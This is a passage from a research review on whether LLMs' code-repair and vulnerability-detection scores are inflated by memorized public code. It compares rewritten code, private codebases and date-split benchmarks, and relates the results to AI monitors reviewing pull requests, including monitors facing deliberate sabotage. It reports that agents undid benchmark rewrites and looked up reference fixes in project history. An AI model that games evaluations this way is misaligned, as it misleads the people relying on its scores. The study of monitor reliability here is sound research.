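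The number of actions may be better evidence, since it draws on all 110 tasks and not just the 19 solved ones. Rewriting increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names were merely confusing, the agent should have needed much more searching in both cases. The increases were also larger in widely used, long-standing projects, which fits the familiarity explanation. But the newer tasks were much harder for this model and took more actions even before the rewriting, so perhaps the agent was already exploring so much that rewriting added little.

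### The same comparison on Java bugs

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave models the faulty function and a failing test. The models didn't have to search for the function, so slower searching can't explain any drop in their performance. The changes to the code were mild, such as replacing a variable's name with a synonym or one kind of loop with another, and human judges had rated them as natural.

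All seven models did worse on bugs from the old Defects4J collection after the code was rewritten, with drops ranging from 4 points for GPT-4o to 16 for Llama 3.1 8B. For one bug, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all ten attempts to fix the original code but in none of its ten attempts on the rewritten version.

The newer collection, GitBug-Java, has bugs from January to October 2023. That is shortly before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so their training data may include some of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 68.1% to 68.4% and GPT-4o from 50.6% to 52.4%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 55.3% to 46.7%. These percentages come from only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

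For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues could also use NLL to check whether scores fell more on familiar code, which has a low NLL. In every model, scores fell most on the 20% of bugs with the lowest NLL. Within the more familiar half of the bugs, NLL had a weak to moderate correlation with the change in score (0.17 to 0.40). But in three of the models, the falls grew again among the least familiar bugs. Memory can't explain this, and models seem to be easily confused by code that is already unfamiliar to them.

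The study's design exaggerates the falls because it counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those fixes were lucky, so a second round of attempts would do slightly worse even if the code stayed the same. But the same rule applied to the newer bugs, and two of the three models showed no fall there, so luck is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

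### When newer tasks suffer just as much

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for random rewriting. The experiment tested four models with two scaffolds on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, which came out a year later. Each of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark had 20 runs per task on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions. The repeated runs matter because an agent often succeeds in one run and fails in the next for no visible reason.

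The rewriting lowered scores by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in only 6 of the 16 combinations. More importantly, the average falls were no smaller on the newer benchmark. The next table applies the formula to these results and to those from *Schrödinger's Code Repository* and De Koning and colleagues. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative fall means the score rose.

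| Study and model | Fall on older tasks | Fall on newer tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| De Koning and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
| De Koning and colleagues, GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 |
| De Koning and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 |
| Mahmud and colleagues, four models with a simple scaffold | 1.3 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
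| Mahmud and colleagues, four models with a richer scaffold | 1.7 | 3.7 | −2.0 |

Three of the six differences point to an effect of familiarity and three point the other way. The mixed results may be due to what the researchers changed. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, which exist inside a single function, and their changes targeted about 7% of the source lines. The names of files, classes and functions stayed the same, so an agent familiar with Django could still use them to locate code. SWE-bench Pro also consists of public projects, and models may be familiar with those too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that superficial changes slightly impair agents than that familiarity doesn't matter.

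In the combination with the largest fall, three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it, so a few tasks can strongly influence the average. In at least one run, an agent noticed the changes in the project's history and undid them before starting on the fix, which would hide some of their effect.

### Other reasons why a rewrite lowers scores

Names help even a reader who has no memory of the code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise Python classes before and after renaming. Renaming lowered the summaries' scores by 11 to 29 points. GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper when it had the original names, but when the names were meaningless it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. Scores changed by less than 6 points on solutions to programming contests, where most variables already have names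 like `a` and `n`.

Le and colleagues also found weak evidence that names trigger memories. They gave models familiar programs with new inputs and asked for the output. GPT-4o sometimes gave the output for the old benchmark input, as if recalling the answer instead of working it out. This happened in 13 cases with the original names and in 5 or 2 after renaming, depending on the type of new name. Renaming therefore removes both useful information and a cue to memory, and we can't tell from a fall in score how much each loss contributed.

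Renaming may hardly matter in short programs. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 small security puzzles and tested 13 model configurations on them. Renaming everything lowered the share of successful attempts only from 98.0% to 97.3%, while combining renaming with several other changes lowered it to 55.7%. Nearly all the failures came from reaching the limit on how much text the model could process, rather than from a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen easy puzzles that models could already solve, but the result still suggests that names help most when an agent has to find its way around a large project, and much less when all the relevant code fits on a page or two.

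A large drop in scores can also be explained without memorization. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote SWE-bench Verified projects so that an agent had to connect information from more files. Across eight models, the average score fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files the agents opened rose from about 5 to 13. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to weak reasoning across files, which is plausible for those changes because they were meant to make the relevant information harder to reach. This explanation fits *Schrödinger's Code Repository* less well, because renaming leaves every piece of information in the same file.

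Finding vulnerabilities is closer to a monitor's job than repairing code is. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' performance on this task fell from 32.8% to 19.1% after changes that preserved the code's behaviour. But agents' results also varied between neighbouring public versions of the same project, which suggests that agents are generally brittle, in addition to any effect of memory.

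### Flaw detection in a public chip design

*AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both detection rate and precision. It used a security competition in which organisers plant flaws in a public hardware design and teams try to find them. The design was OpenTitan, an open-source security chip whose circuits are written in code, with 50 flaws planted across 26 of its components. The reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had to say whether a piece of code was flawed, point to the lines responsible and explain the problem.

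The researchers built four detectors, which differed in what the models received. The first got only a diff, a list of the differences between the flawed code and the public original, and had a detection rate of 83.3%. The second got the complete flawed code and could retrieve related parts of the original project, and its rate was 75.0%. The third could also retrieve the project's development history, while the fourth had the second detector's material plus a catalogue of common hardware weaknesses. Both had a rate of 77.1%.

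Rostami and colleagues then rewrote the code without changing its behaviour and retested the first and fourth detectors. The first two columns below give their results, averaged over both models. The other two columns are calculated from those results, assuming each warning refers to one suspected flaw.

| Detector and code | Detection rate | Precision | Flaws found, out of 50 | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
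| Diff only, original code | 83.3% | 67.2% | about 42 | about 62 |
| Diff only, fully rewritten | 54.3% | 15.5% | about 27 | about 175 |
| Retrieval and catalogue, original code | 77.1% | 69.2% | about 39 | about 56 |
| Retrieval and catalogue, fully rewritten | 48.9% | 15.3% | about 24 | about 160 |

The detectors found about a third fewer flaws while raising almost three times as many warnings. For the diff detector, false alarms rose from about 20 to almost 150. The fall in the detection rate may understate how much worse the detectors became, because a detector that raises more warnings will catch more real flaws by luck. If they had raised only as many warnings as before, they would probably have found even fewer flaws.

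Rostami and colleagues conclude that the detectors were comparing versions of the code rather than reasoning about security. The rise in false alarms gives this conclusion some support. A reviewer that understood the circuits should have recognised most of the harmless changes as safe, but these models often flagged them.

But the experiment doesn't justify stating the conclusion so firmly. The first detector received only a comparison, so it could do nothing but compare. The rewriting also deliberately added harmless changes, which gave this detector many more differences to judge. A human expert with the same list would probably have raised more false alarms too. The rewriting may also have made it harder for the fourth detector to retrieve the matching parts of the original. Every detector had access to the original design, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 50 flaws the models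 could have found by reasoning alone.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test what the models remember from training. Both may well have trained on OpenTitan, which is public, but a detector that is given the original code, or can look it up, has little need to remember it. The experiment shows how much a reviewer gains from having a clean version to compare with. Remembering a famous project could help in the same way, though less strongly and less reliably. To test that, researchers would have to withhold the original and compare results on a well-known design with results on an unfamiliar one.

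The results are still relevant to monitors. Rostami and colleagues consider access to a clean original unrealistic, because companies that check their own chip designs don't have one. A monitor that reviews pull requests usually does have the earlier version of the code and can legitimately compare the two. But comparing versions was unrealistically informative in the competition, where anyone could locate the planted flaws by comparing the files with the public design. An ordinary pull request consists mostly of harmless changes, which may hide a flaw. In that respect, the precision of about 15% may be a better guide to daily use than the 67% to 69% on the original files. It is a rough guide at best, because harmless changes in real work have a purpose that the monitor can check against the task description, and real flaws are much rarer than in the competition.

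## How well do models find flaws in private code?

Models seem to find fewer flaws in private code than in public code, and to raise more false alarms. In the most direct comparison, five models found an average of 67% of the flaws in public Java projects but only 45% of those in a company's private product. A plausible cause is that the private code was unfamiliar to the models. But the private set had just 35 flaws, all from one product, and they may have been harder to find.

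Private code is tested as it was written, so a fall in scores can't be due to clumsy new names, which could explain the fall in the rewriting experiments. But the public and private sets have no flaws in common, so their flaws may differ in other ways besides how familiar they are to the models.

### A hundred public flaws and 35 private ones

Companies rarely share their code, let alone a list of its security flaws. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025) had access to both for *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* because two of the five authors work at CQSE, a software company in Munich. They listed ten datasets used in earlier studies of flaw detection, all drawn from open-source code.

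CQSE sells Teamscale, a program that checks the quality of other software. Teamscale has more than 1.7 million lines of code, a history of over ten years and a development team of more than 30 people. CQSE records security bugs and their fixes in an internal tracker. The researchers took 35 vulnerabilities from it, each confirmed by security experts. None has a CVE record, and neither the code nor the bug reports are public, so the models are very unlikely to have trained on them.

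The public flaws came from CWE-Bench-Java, a collection of 120 open-source Java projects with one catalogued vulnerability each. Dozono and colleagues used 100 of the projects and left out the rest for technical reasons, such as files too long for the models to read.

For each flaw, the model received the full pre-fix text of every file that the human fix changed. Its task was to list vulnerabilities and, for each one, the methods (functions that belong to a class) that needed fixing. It could list several vulnerabilities or none. It had one attempt and couldn't search the rest of the project.

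A flaw counted as found if the model named at least one method that the human fix had changed. For example, one of the public flaws is in a library for ZIP archives. Its `process` method unpacks files without checking whether a file's name leads outside the target folder, and the fix adds that check. A model that named `process` got credit for finding the flaw, even if it named the method for the wrong reason, because it didn't have to explain what was wrong.

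Every listed vulnerability that included none of the changed methods counted as a false alarm. Some of these may have been real flaws that nobody had recorded, or other valid places to fix the known flaw.

This task is closer to a monitor's work than repair is, but the researchers made it easier by picking the right files in advance and including a flaw in every set, so precision would be lower in ordinary work. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran both AI-based and traditional tools on 24 active open-source projects. It examined 6,442 of the warnings and classified 5,896 as false alarms, a precision of about 8%.

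### All five models did worse on the private flaws

Besides precision and the detection rate, Dozono and colleagues report F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and detection rate are both high, so a model can't get a good score by flagging everything. On the private code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.22 and a detection rate of 0.40, which gives an F1 of 0.28.

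| Model | Detection rate: public, private | Precision: public, private | F1: public, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75%, 40% | 46%, 22% | 0.57, 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74%, 57% | 39%, 26% | 0.51, 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 76%, 57% | 67%, 45% | 0.71, 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 26% | 65%, 43% | 0.51, 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 68%, 46% | 62%, 36% | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Average | 67%, 45% | 56%, 34% | 0.59, 0.37 |

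Every model did worse on all three measures. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average F1 fell by about 20 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate fell the most, from 75% to 40%.

Suppose a company tests this model on public projects and then uses it to review 100 of its own files, each with one flaw. Based on the test, the company would expect the model to miss 25 flaws, but the model would miss 60 if it did as badly as it did on Teamscale.

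A monitor will also raise more false alarms on private code, as all five tested models did. The published rates imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised about 90 false alarms per 100 public flaws and about 140 per 100 private ones. The models got worse at telling flawed methods from sound ones, because if they had only become more cautious about reporting flaws, false alarms would have fallen. Part of the increase could still be due to longer files, which contain more code that a model could wrongly flag, and Dozono and colleagues don't report file lengths.

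The public test was also a poor guide to which model to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored within two points of each other on the public flaws, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17 points below the other two on the private ones. That gap is only six flaws, so it could be partly luck.

### How little 35 flaws can settle

There are so few private flaws that each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the results), calculated from the published detection rates.

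| Model | Private flaws found, out of 35 | Interval for the private detection rate | Fall from public to private, in points | Interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26% to 56% | 35 | 16 to 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 41% to 72% | 17 | −1 to 35 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 41% to 72% | 19 | 1 to 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 14% to 42% | 16 | −2 to 31 |
| o3-mini | 16 | 30% to 62% | 22 | 4 to 40 |

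Claude 3.5 Sonnet might therefore miss between 44 and 74 of the 100 flawed files in the example. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the data are compatible with no fall in the detection rate. The researchers' own significance tests gave similar results. The fall in precision was significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no significant fall on any measure. Its falls were about as large as those of the other models, but it found so few flaws in either set that chance could explain the falls.

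Even these wide intervals are too narrow for private code in general. They are calculated as if the 35 flaws were a random sample, but one team wrote all of the code. The intervals give a fair idea of how these models would do on other flaws in Teamscale, but another company's results could easily fall outside them.

The five models are also several generations old, and the flaws were accidental. The figures illustrate how misleading a public test can be, but they don't predict how well a current monitor would perform, especially against deliberate sabotage.

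### Were the private flaws harder to find?

Dozono and colleagues call their results strong evidence that contamination inflates scores. Their significance tests alone can't support that claim, because the tests show that the models scored differently on the two sets but not why. The researchers acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, with unusually complex flaws or difficult subject matter.

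Teamscale's flaws may have been harder to find for several reasons. Its developers review each other's code and use automated security scanners, which probably catch many of the obvious flaws early and leave the subtle ones. Teamscale is also about six times as large as the average public project in the study. A flaw in a large program may depend on code in files that the fix didn't change, and the models never saw those files. The team's coding style is also fairly consistent, so a model that struggles with one part of Teamscale will probably struggle with the rest.

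All five models did worse, and they come from three different companies, so the fall is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all five reviewed the same 35 flaws, and if those flaws were hard, every model would have done worse.

A conventional scanner would have been a useful control, since it has no memory of public projects. If its detection rate had also fallen by 20 points, harder code would be the obvious explanation. Without that control, we can't say how much of the fall was due to the code being unfamiliar.

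An earlier study that Dozono and colleagues cite, Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024), also found mixed results when it compared how well models complete and summarise open-source and private code. The models did significantly worse on private C++ code, but not on private C# code. This suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't always cause a large drop in performance.

### Results by type of flaw

The two sets contained different mixes of flaws. Dozono and colleagues sorted all the flaws into two groups. *Injection* flaws let an attacker slip commands or code into a program's input, and *access control* flaws let someone reach things they shouldn't. The public set had 54 injection flaws and 46 access control flaws, while the private set had 10 injection flaws and 25 access control flaws.

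This difference can't explain the fall. On the public code, the models found more of the access control flaws (72% on average) than of the injection flaws (63%), so a set with Teamscale's larger share of access control flaws should have been slightly easier. Reweighting the public results to match Teamscale's mix raises the average public detection rate from 67% to about 70% and widens the gap from 22 points to 24.

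The type of flaw may still matter within each group. All 46 public access control flaws are cases of path traversal, in which a program lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, as in the ZIP library. This is a well-known pattern that a model can learn to recognise in any codebase. The private flaws were not labelled as precisely. Some may have been missing permission checks, which a reviewer can only spot by knowing who should be allowed to do what in Teamscale.

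The results fit this explanation fairly well. The average detection rate fell by 28 points for access control flaws but by only 15 for injection flaws, where the two sets may have been more alike. GPT-4o's F1 for access control flaws dropped from 0.80 to 0.45. For injection flaws, it did slightly better on the private code, as its detection rate rose from 69% to 70% and its precision from 59% to 64%.

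But the 70% is only seven of ten flaws, and its confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's detection rate also fell by about the same amount in both groups (36 and 34 points), which isn't what we'd expect from a difference in flaw types.

### Results by date of the CVE record

Dozono and colleagues also checked the public set for signs that models relied on memory. They compared 81 flaws with CVE records from before 2023 to 19 with records from 2023 or later. A model that relies on remembered records and fixes should do worse on the newer flaws. The table also gives each model's knowledge cutoff and its detection rate on the private code.

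| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Public flaws, record before 2023 | Public flaws, record from 2023 on | Private flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 80% | 58% | 57% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 73% | 47% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 42% | 42% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 75% | 68% | 57% |

Only GPT-4o and o3-mini did significantly worse on the newer flaws. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 22 points, and o3-mini's detection rate and F1 fell by about 25 points each.

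The researchers call the results inconclusive, but the pattern roughly fits the models' training cutoffs. Of the 19 newer records, 18 are from 2023, so both Claude models could have seen nearly all of them in training. We should therefore expect memory to make little difference for the Claude models and more for the two OpenAI models, which have the earliest cutoffs. GPT-4o and o3-mini also did almost exactly as badly on the newer public flaws as on the private ones, as we'd expect if they had no useful memory of either.

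This is weak evidence, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro has nearly the same training cutoff as the OpenAI models, and its detection rate didn't change. GPT-4o's 58% is based on only 19 flaws, so its confidence interval runs from 36% to 77%. Only three of the 15 significance tests on this split were significant, all narrowly. Even the OpenAI models could have seen records from the first nine months of 2023.

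Even if a flaw was reported recently, the code may still be in the models' training data, because it may have been public for years before the report. This is a general problem for tests that rely on dates. Dozono and colleagues also suggest that AI assistants helped write some of the newer code, which could make it resemble the code the models were trained on.

### Repair tasks in code from startups

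A much larger comparison of public and private code is available for repair. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. It works like SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks are larger, with reference fixes that average 107 changed lines across four files. There are three sets of tasks:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
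- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps these tasks secret to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, which Scale bought from startups.

The commercial set is the only one made up of private code. In the held-out set, only the tasks are secret. Models may have trained on the projects themselves, so the set isn't held-out code in the sense used here.

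The next table compares the four models that Scale ran with the same scaffold on both sets. The public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The commercial scores are Scale's figures as of September 2026, reproduced by Morph, which sells access to coding models. The intervals are calculated from Scale's margins of error.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall, in points | Interval for the fall |
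|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | −2 to 12 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 4 to 16 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3 to 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 9 to 23 |

All four models solved fewer commercial tasks than public ones, by about 10 points on average. As with the vulnerabilities in Teamscale, the models' ranking on public code did not reliably predict their ranking on commercial code. GPT-5.4 scored seven points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the public set but about four points lower on the commercial set, although the second difference is within the margin of error.

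The leaderboards also show much larger falls, such as Claude Sonnet 4's from 42.7% of the public tasks to 9.1% of the commercial ones. These are misleading because Scale changed its settings over time, and some runs stopped after 50 turns while others could continue for 250. In Scale's early runs, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, a fall of about 8 points. Its public score later rose to 41.8%, with a higher reasoning setting and, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, a limit of 250 turns. Subtracting the old commercial score from the new public one gives a fall of 27 points, most of which is unrelated to the code.

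### Secrecy is only one of the differences

Scale interprets the lower commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models cope with unseen code. But it chose public projects with copyleft licences because it expected AI developers to avoid training on them. If developers did avoid them, the models hadn't seen the public code either, so familiarity can't explain their higher scores on it. Familiarity might explain the difference if developers trained on that code anyway, but then the public set is less resistant to contamination than Scale intended.

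The sets also differ in maturity. The commercial code comes from early-stage startups, while the public projects have many users and thorough documentation. Scores also vary widely between projects. Scale Labs reports that every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved more than half in others. With only 11 projects in one set and 18 in the other, a gap of 10 points could depend on which projects Scale chose. The intervals in the table don't account for that choice.

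Private coding tasks can be quite different from public ones. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compares a public benchmark with tasks from a company's own Java code, for which a model had to write tests that reproduce the reported problem. Descriptions of the private issues averaged 94 words, against 164 for the public ones. The private code changes were much larger, averaging 362 lines, partly because most of the private issues asked for new features. The description matched the code change in 81% of the private cases, compared with 98% of the public ones. Tasks with short, inaccurate descriptions and large changes would be hard even for a model that knew the code well.

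Scale's experts rewrote the task descriptions in all three sets of SWE-bench Pro, which should remove some of these differences. But rewriting the descriptions can't make a startup's code as tidy or well documented as an established project's.

Some agents may also have looked up the answers instead of remembering them. Morph describes a March 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6, using the same scaffold as in Scale's tests, looked up the reference fix in the project's stored history in 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't published which version of the scaffold it used for each score. If agents could do this more often in one set than in the other, it would distort the comparison for reasons unrelated to training data.

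### OpenAI's audit of the public tasks

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation later that year, after an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

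The faults distort scores in both directions. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some descriptions point to the wrong behaviour, so a reasonable solution can fail. Other tests accept incomplete solutions. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so the best models must be passing a good number of them. Lax tests probably account for some of these passes. Models may pass other broken tasks from memory, as with the `edit_only` task from SWE-bench Verified, but the audit doesn't show how many.

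These faults matter for the comparison with private code because OpenAI audited only the public set. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the sound tasks in either set and fails all the broken ones. If 30% of the public tasks are broken, it will score 42% on them. If 45% of the commercial tasks are broken, it will score 33% there. That nine-point gap is about as large as the real one, even though the model is equally good at both kinds of code. If instead a smaller share of the commercial tasks than of the public ones were broken, the model would score higher on the commercial set.

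Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks in September 2026, according to Morph. The public scores in the table are from the original 731 tasks, so they remain uncertain.

### Tests of newer models

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro with Anthropic's scaffold, but it has no score on the commercial set. We therefore don't know whether the gap between public and private code has narrowed for models of this generation.

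Newer models still score low on private repair tasks. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks and no matching public tasks for comparison. The low score may therefore reflect how hard the work is, and we can't tell from it how much better the model would have done on familiar code.

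Recent benchmarks for flaw detection still rely on public code. Li, Jiang and colleagues used 265 known vulnerabilities from real-world projects in C, C++ and Java, and *RealVuln* (2026) draws on 26 public Python projects. *RealVuln* warns that models may have memorized some of the flaws, which would inflate their detection rates.

As a partial safeguard against memorisation, the researchers included 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look vulnerable. They argue that knowing a file has a flaw doesn't help a model avoid flagging the safe parts of that file. This is true if the model has only a vague memory of the flaw, but a model that has memorised which function the maintainers fixed could flag that function and ignore the traps. It would then score well on both detection and precision without analysing the code. The researchers plan to add projects published after the models' knowledge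 cutoffs.

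## Do newer benchmarks and newly found flaws rule out memory?

AI models have found many flaws that nobody had reported, so they don't only detect flaws they have read about. But many of these flaws were in well-known projects, whose code was probably in the models' training data. Newer benchmarks usually draw on the same projects and often contain too few recent flaws to show whether memory raises scores.

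### How testing by date works, and how it fails

Testing by date means using only material published after a model's knowledge cutoff. Testers often compare the model's score on this material with its score on older flaws. A much lower score on the newer flaws would suggest that memory helped with the older ones. The study of Teamscale used this approach in its date split, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* used it in its newer tasks.

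A date split addresses only the model's memory of the flaw. Even if someone reported a Django bug last month, the model may still know Django's code and layout.

Faulty code may also have been public long before anyone reported the flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of security flaws, describes nine unreported flaws that had been in public code for at least 969 days on average. A test that dates flaws by when they were reported would count all nine as new.

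Researchers also have to guess at some cutoff dates, because some developers give only a month and others give nothing. Few flaws are recent enough to use, especially for the latest models. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three CVE records from after the models' cutoffs, so it gives no before-and-after comparison. The result would have depended on how difficult those three flaws happened to be.

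### New projects that contain old code

Using only new projects doesn't rule out memory, because programmers often copy old code into them. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage test that can detect contamination from this copied code. The test needs only a model's written answers, so it also works on commercial models.

The first stage checks whether a model has seen a project. It looks for code that the project repeats and picks out a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the preceding text. The model receives the text up to that word and writes many continuations. If any of them supplies exactly the missing word, the query counts as a hit. Some hits will be lucky guesses, so the test calculates how likely it would be to get at least this many hits on an unseen project:

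$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i}\,(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

Here n is the number of queries, k is the number of hits and P₀ is the rate of lucky hits. Wu and colleagues got the best results with P₀ set to about 8% for Python and 20% for Java, because Java is more repetitive. With 50 queries on an unseen Python project, we'd expect about four lucky hits, and eight or more would occur only about 4% of the time. A p below 5% counts as a strong sign that the model has seen the project. In practice, the test also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

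Without questioning the model, the second stage checks whether a particular bug fix was still in the project's public code at the model's cutoff. If it was, a model that has seen the project has probably seen the fix too.

Wu and colleagues measured the test's error rate on three open models whose training data is public. Across six collections of bugs, the complete test wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean samples. The first stage alone was less reliable, with a false-positive rate between zero and 30% depending on the model and the collection. However, 90.3% of its false positives were new projects that reused older code, so the model had seen some of their code.

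Wu and colleagues then applied the first stage to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. They used 580 projects created between October and December 2023, almost entirely after the stated cutoffs of the three models they tested. They report that about 15% of the projects showed strong signs of memorization, but their counts are slightly lower, at 78 projects (13%) for CodeLlama-34B, 82 (14%) for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 (12%) for GPT-4o. One project flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects, and a similar project with the same name had been on GitHub since 2018.

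Up to 29 of the 580 projects could have been flagged by chance, since the threshold allows a 5% error rate. But the test relies on repeated code, so it could miss a project that copied an old file only once. Though the exact share is uncertain, a recent creation date doesn't guarantee that the code is unfamiliar.

The models also completed code more accurately in the flagged projects, by up to 60% in relative terms. Memory could explain this, but copied code may be more conventional and so easier to predict.

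### Removing the fixes that models had probably seen

Wu and colleagues also used BenchChecker on SWE-bench Verified. All the commercial models they analysed appeared to have been trained on all 12 projects. Wu and colleagues then removed every task whose fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. In the remaining tasks, developers had rewritten or deleted the fix by then, so the model was less likely to have learned it.

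Scores fell on the remaining tasks, but those tasks were also harder. For Claude 4, tasks that take an engineer one to four hours made up 14% of the remaining set, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. To correct for this, we calculated from the published counts the score we'd expect if the model had done as well at each difficulty level as it did on the full benchmark. The third column below shows this score.

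| Model (best submission) | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks, expected | Remaining tasks, actual | Unexplained fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 68.7% | 64.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 73.4% | 70.1% | 3.3 |

Harder tasks explain about half of the fall for Claude 4. The other half could easily be chance, because only 129 to 174 tasks remained for each model. The 10.8 points for GPT-4o are harder to attribute to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination matters less for newer models, and the corrected figures support this for the 2025 models.

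They also report relative falls of more than 20% in success rates on tasks that take one to four hours, but the groups of tasks are small. Claude 4 solved 14 of 42 such tasks in the full benchmark and 6 of the 25 that remained, so one more success would have roughly halved the gap.

Even a large fall wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, because code that developers later rewrote may have been confusing in ways the difficulty ratings don't capture. A model could also have learned a deleted fix from an older copy of the project, in which case the fall would understate the effect of memory.

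### PrimeVul and the first generation of detectors

Duplicates and dates were already a problem when researchers trained their own flaw detectors. They typically split a collection of functions at random into training and test sets. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that the two sets often overlapped. Exact copies of training functions made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, a popular collection, and 18.9% in CVEFixes. A detector could also be trained on the corrected version of a function and then tested on the older, faulty version.

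Their own collection, PrimeVul, has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable C and C++ functions. They removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. They sorted the functions by date, used the oldest 80% for training and kept the newest 10% for testing.

StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The BigVul-trained version scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised this to only 18%.

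But duplicates can explain only a small part of a 65-point fall, since they made up about an eighth of BigVul's vulnerable test functions. PrimeVul's labels were also more accurate, at 86% to 92% correct, whereas an earlier review found that only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul really were. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, at about 2.7% of the test set, which lowers precision and therefore F1. Ding and colleagues made all these changes at once, so we can't tell how much the split by date contributed.

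### Why later models still fail PrimeVul's pairs

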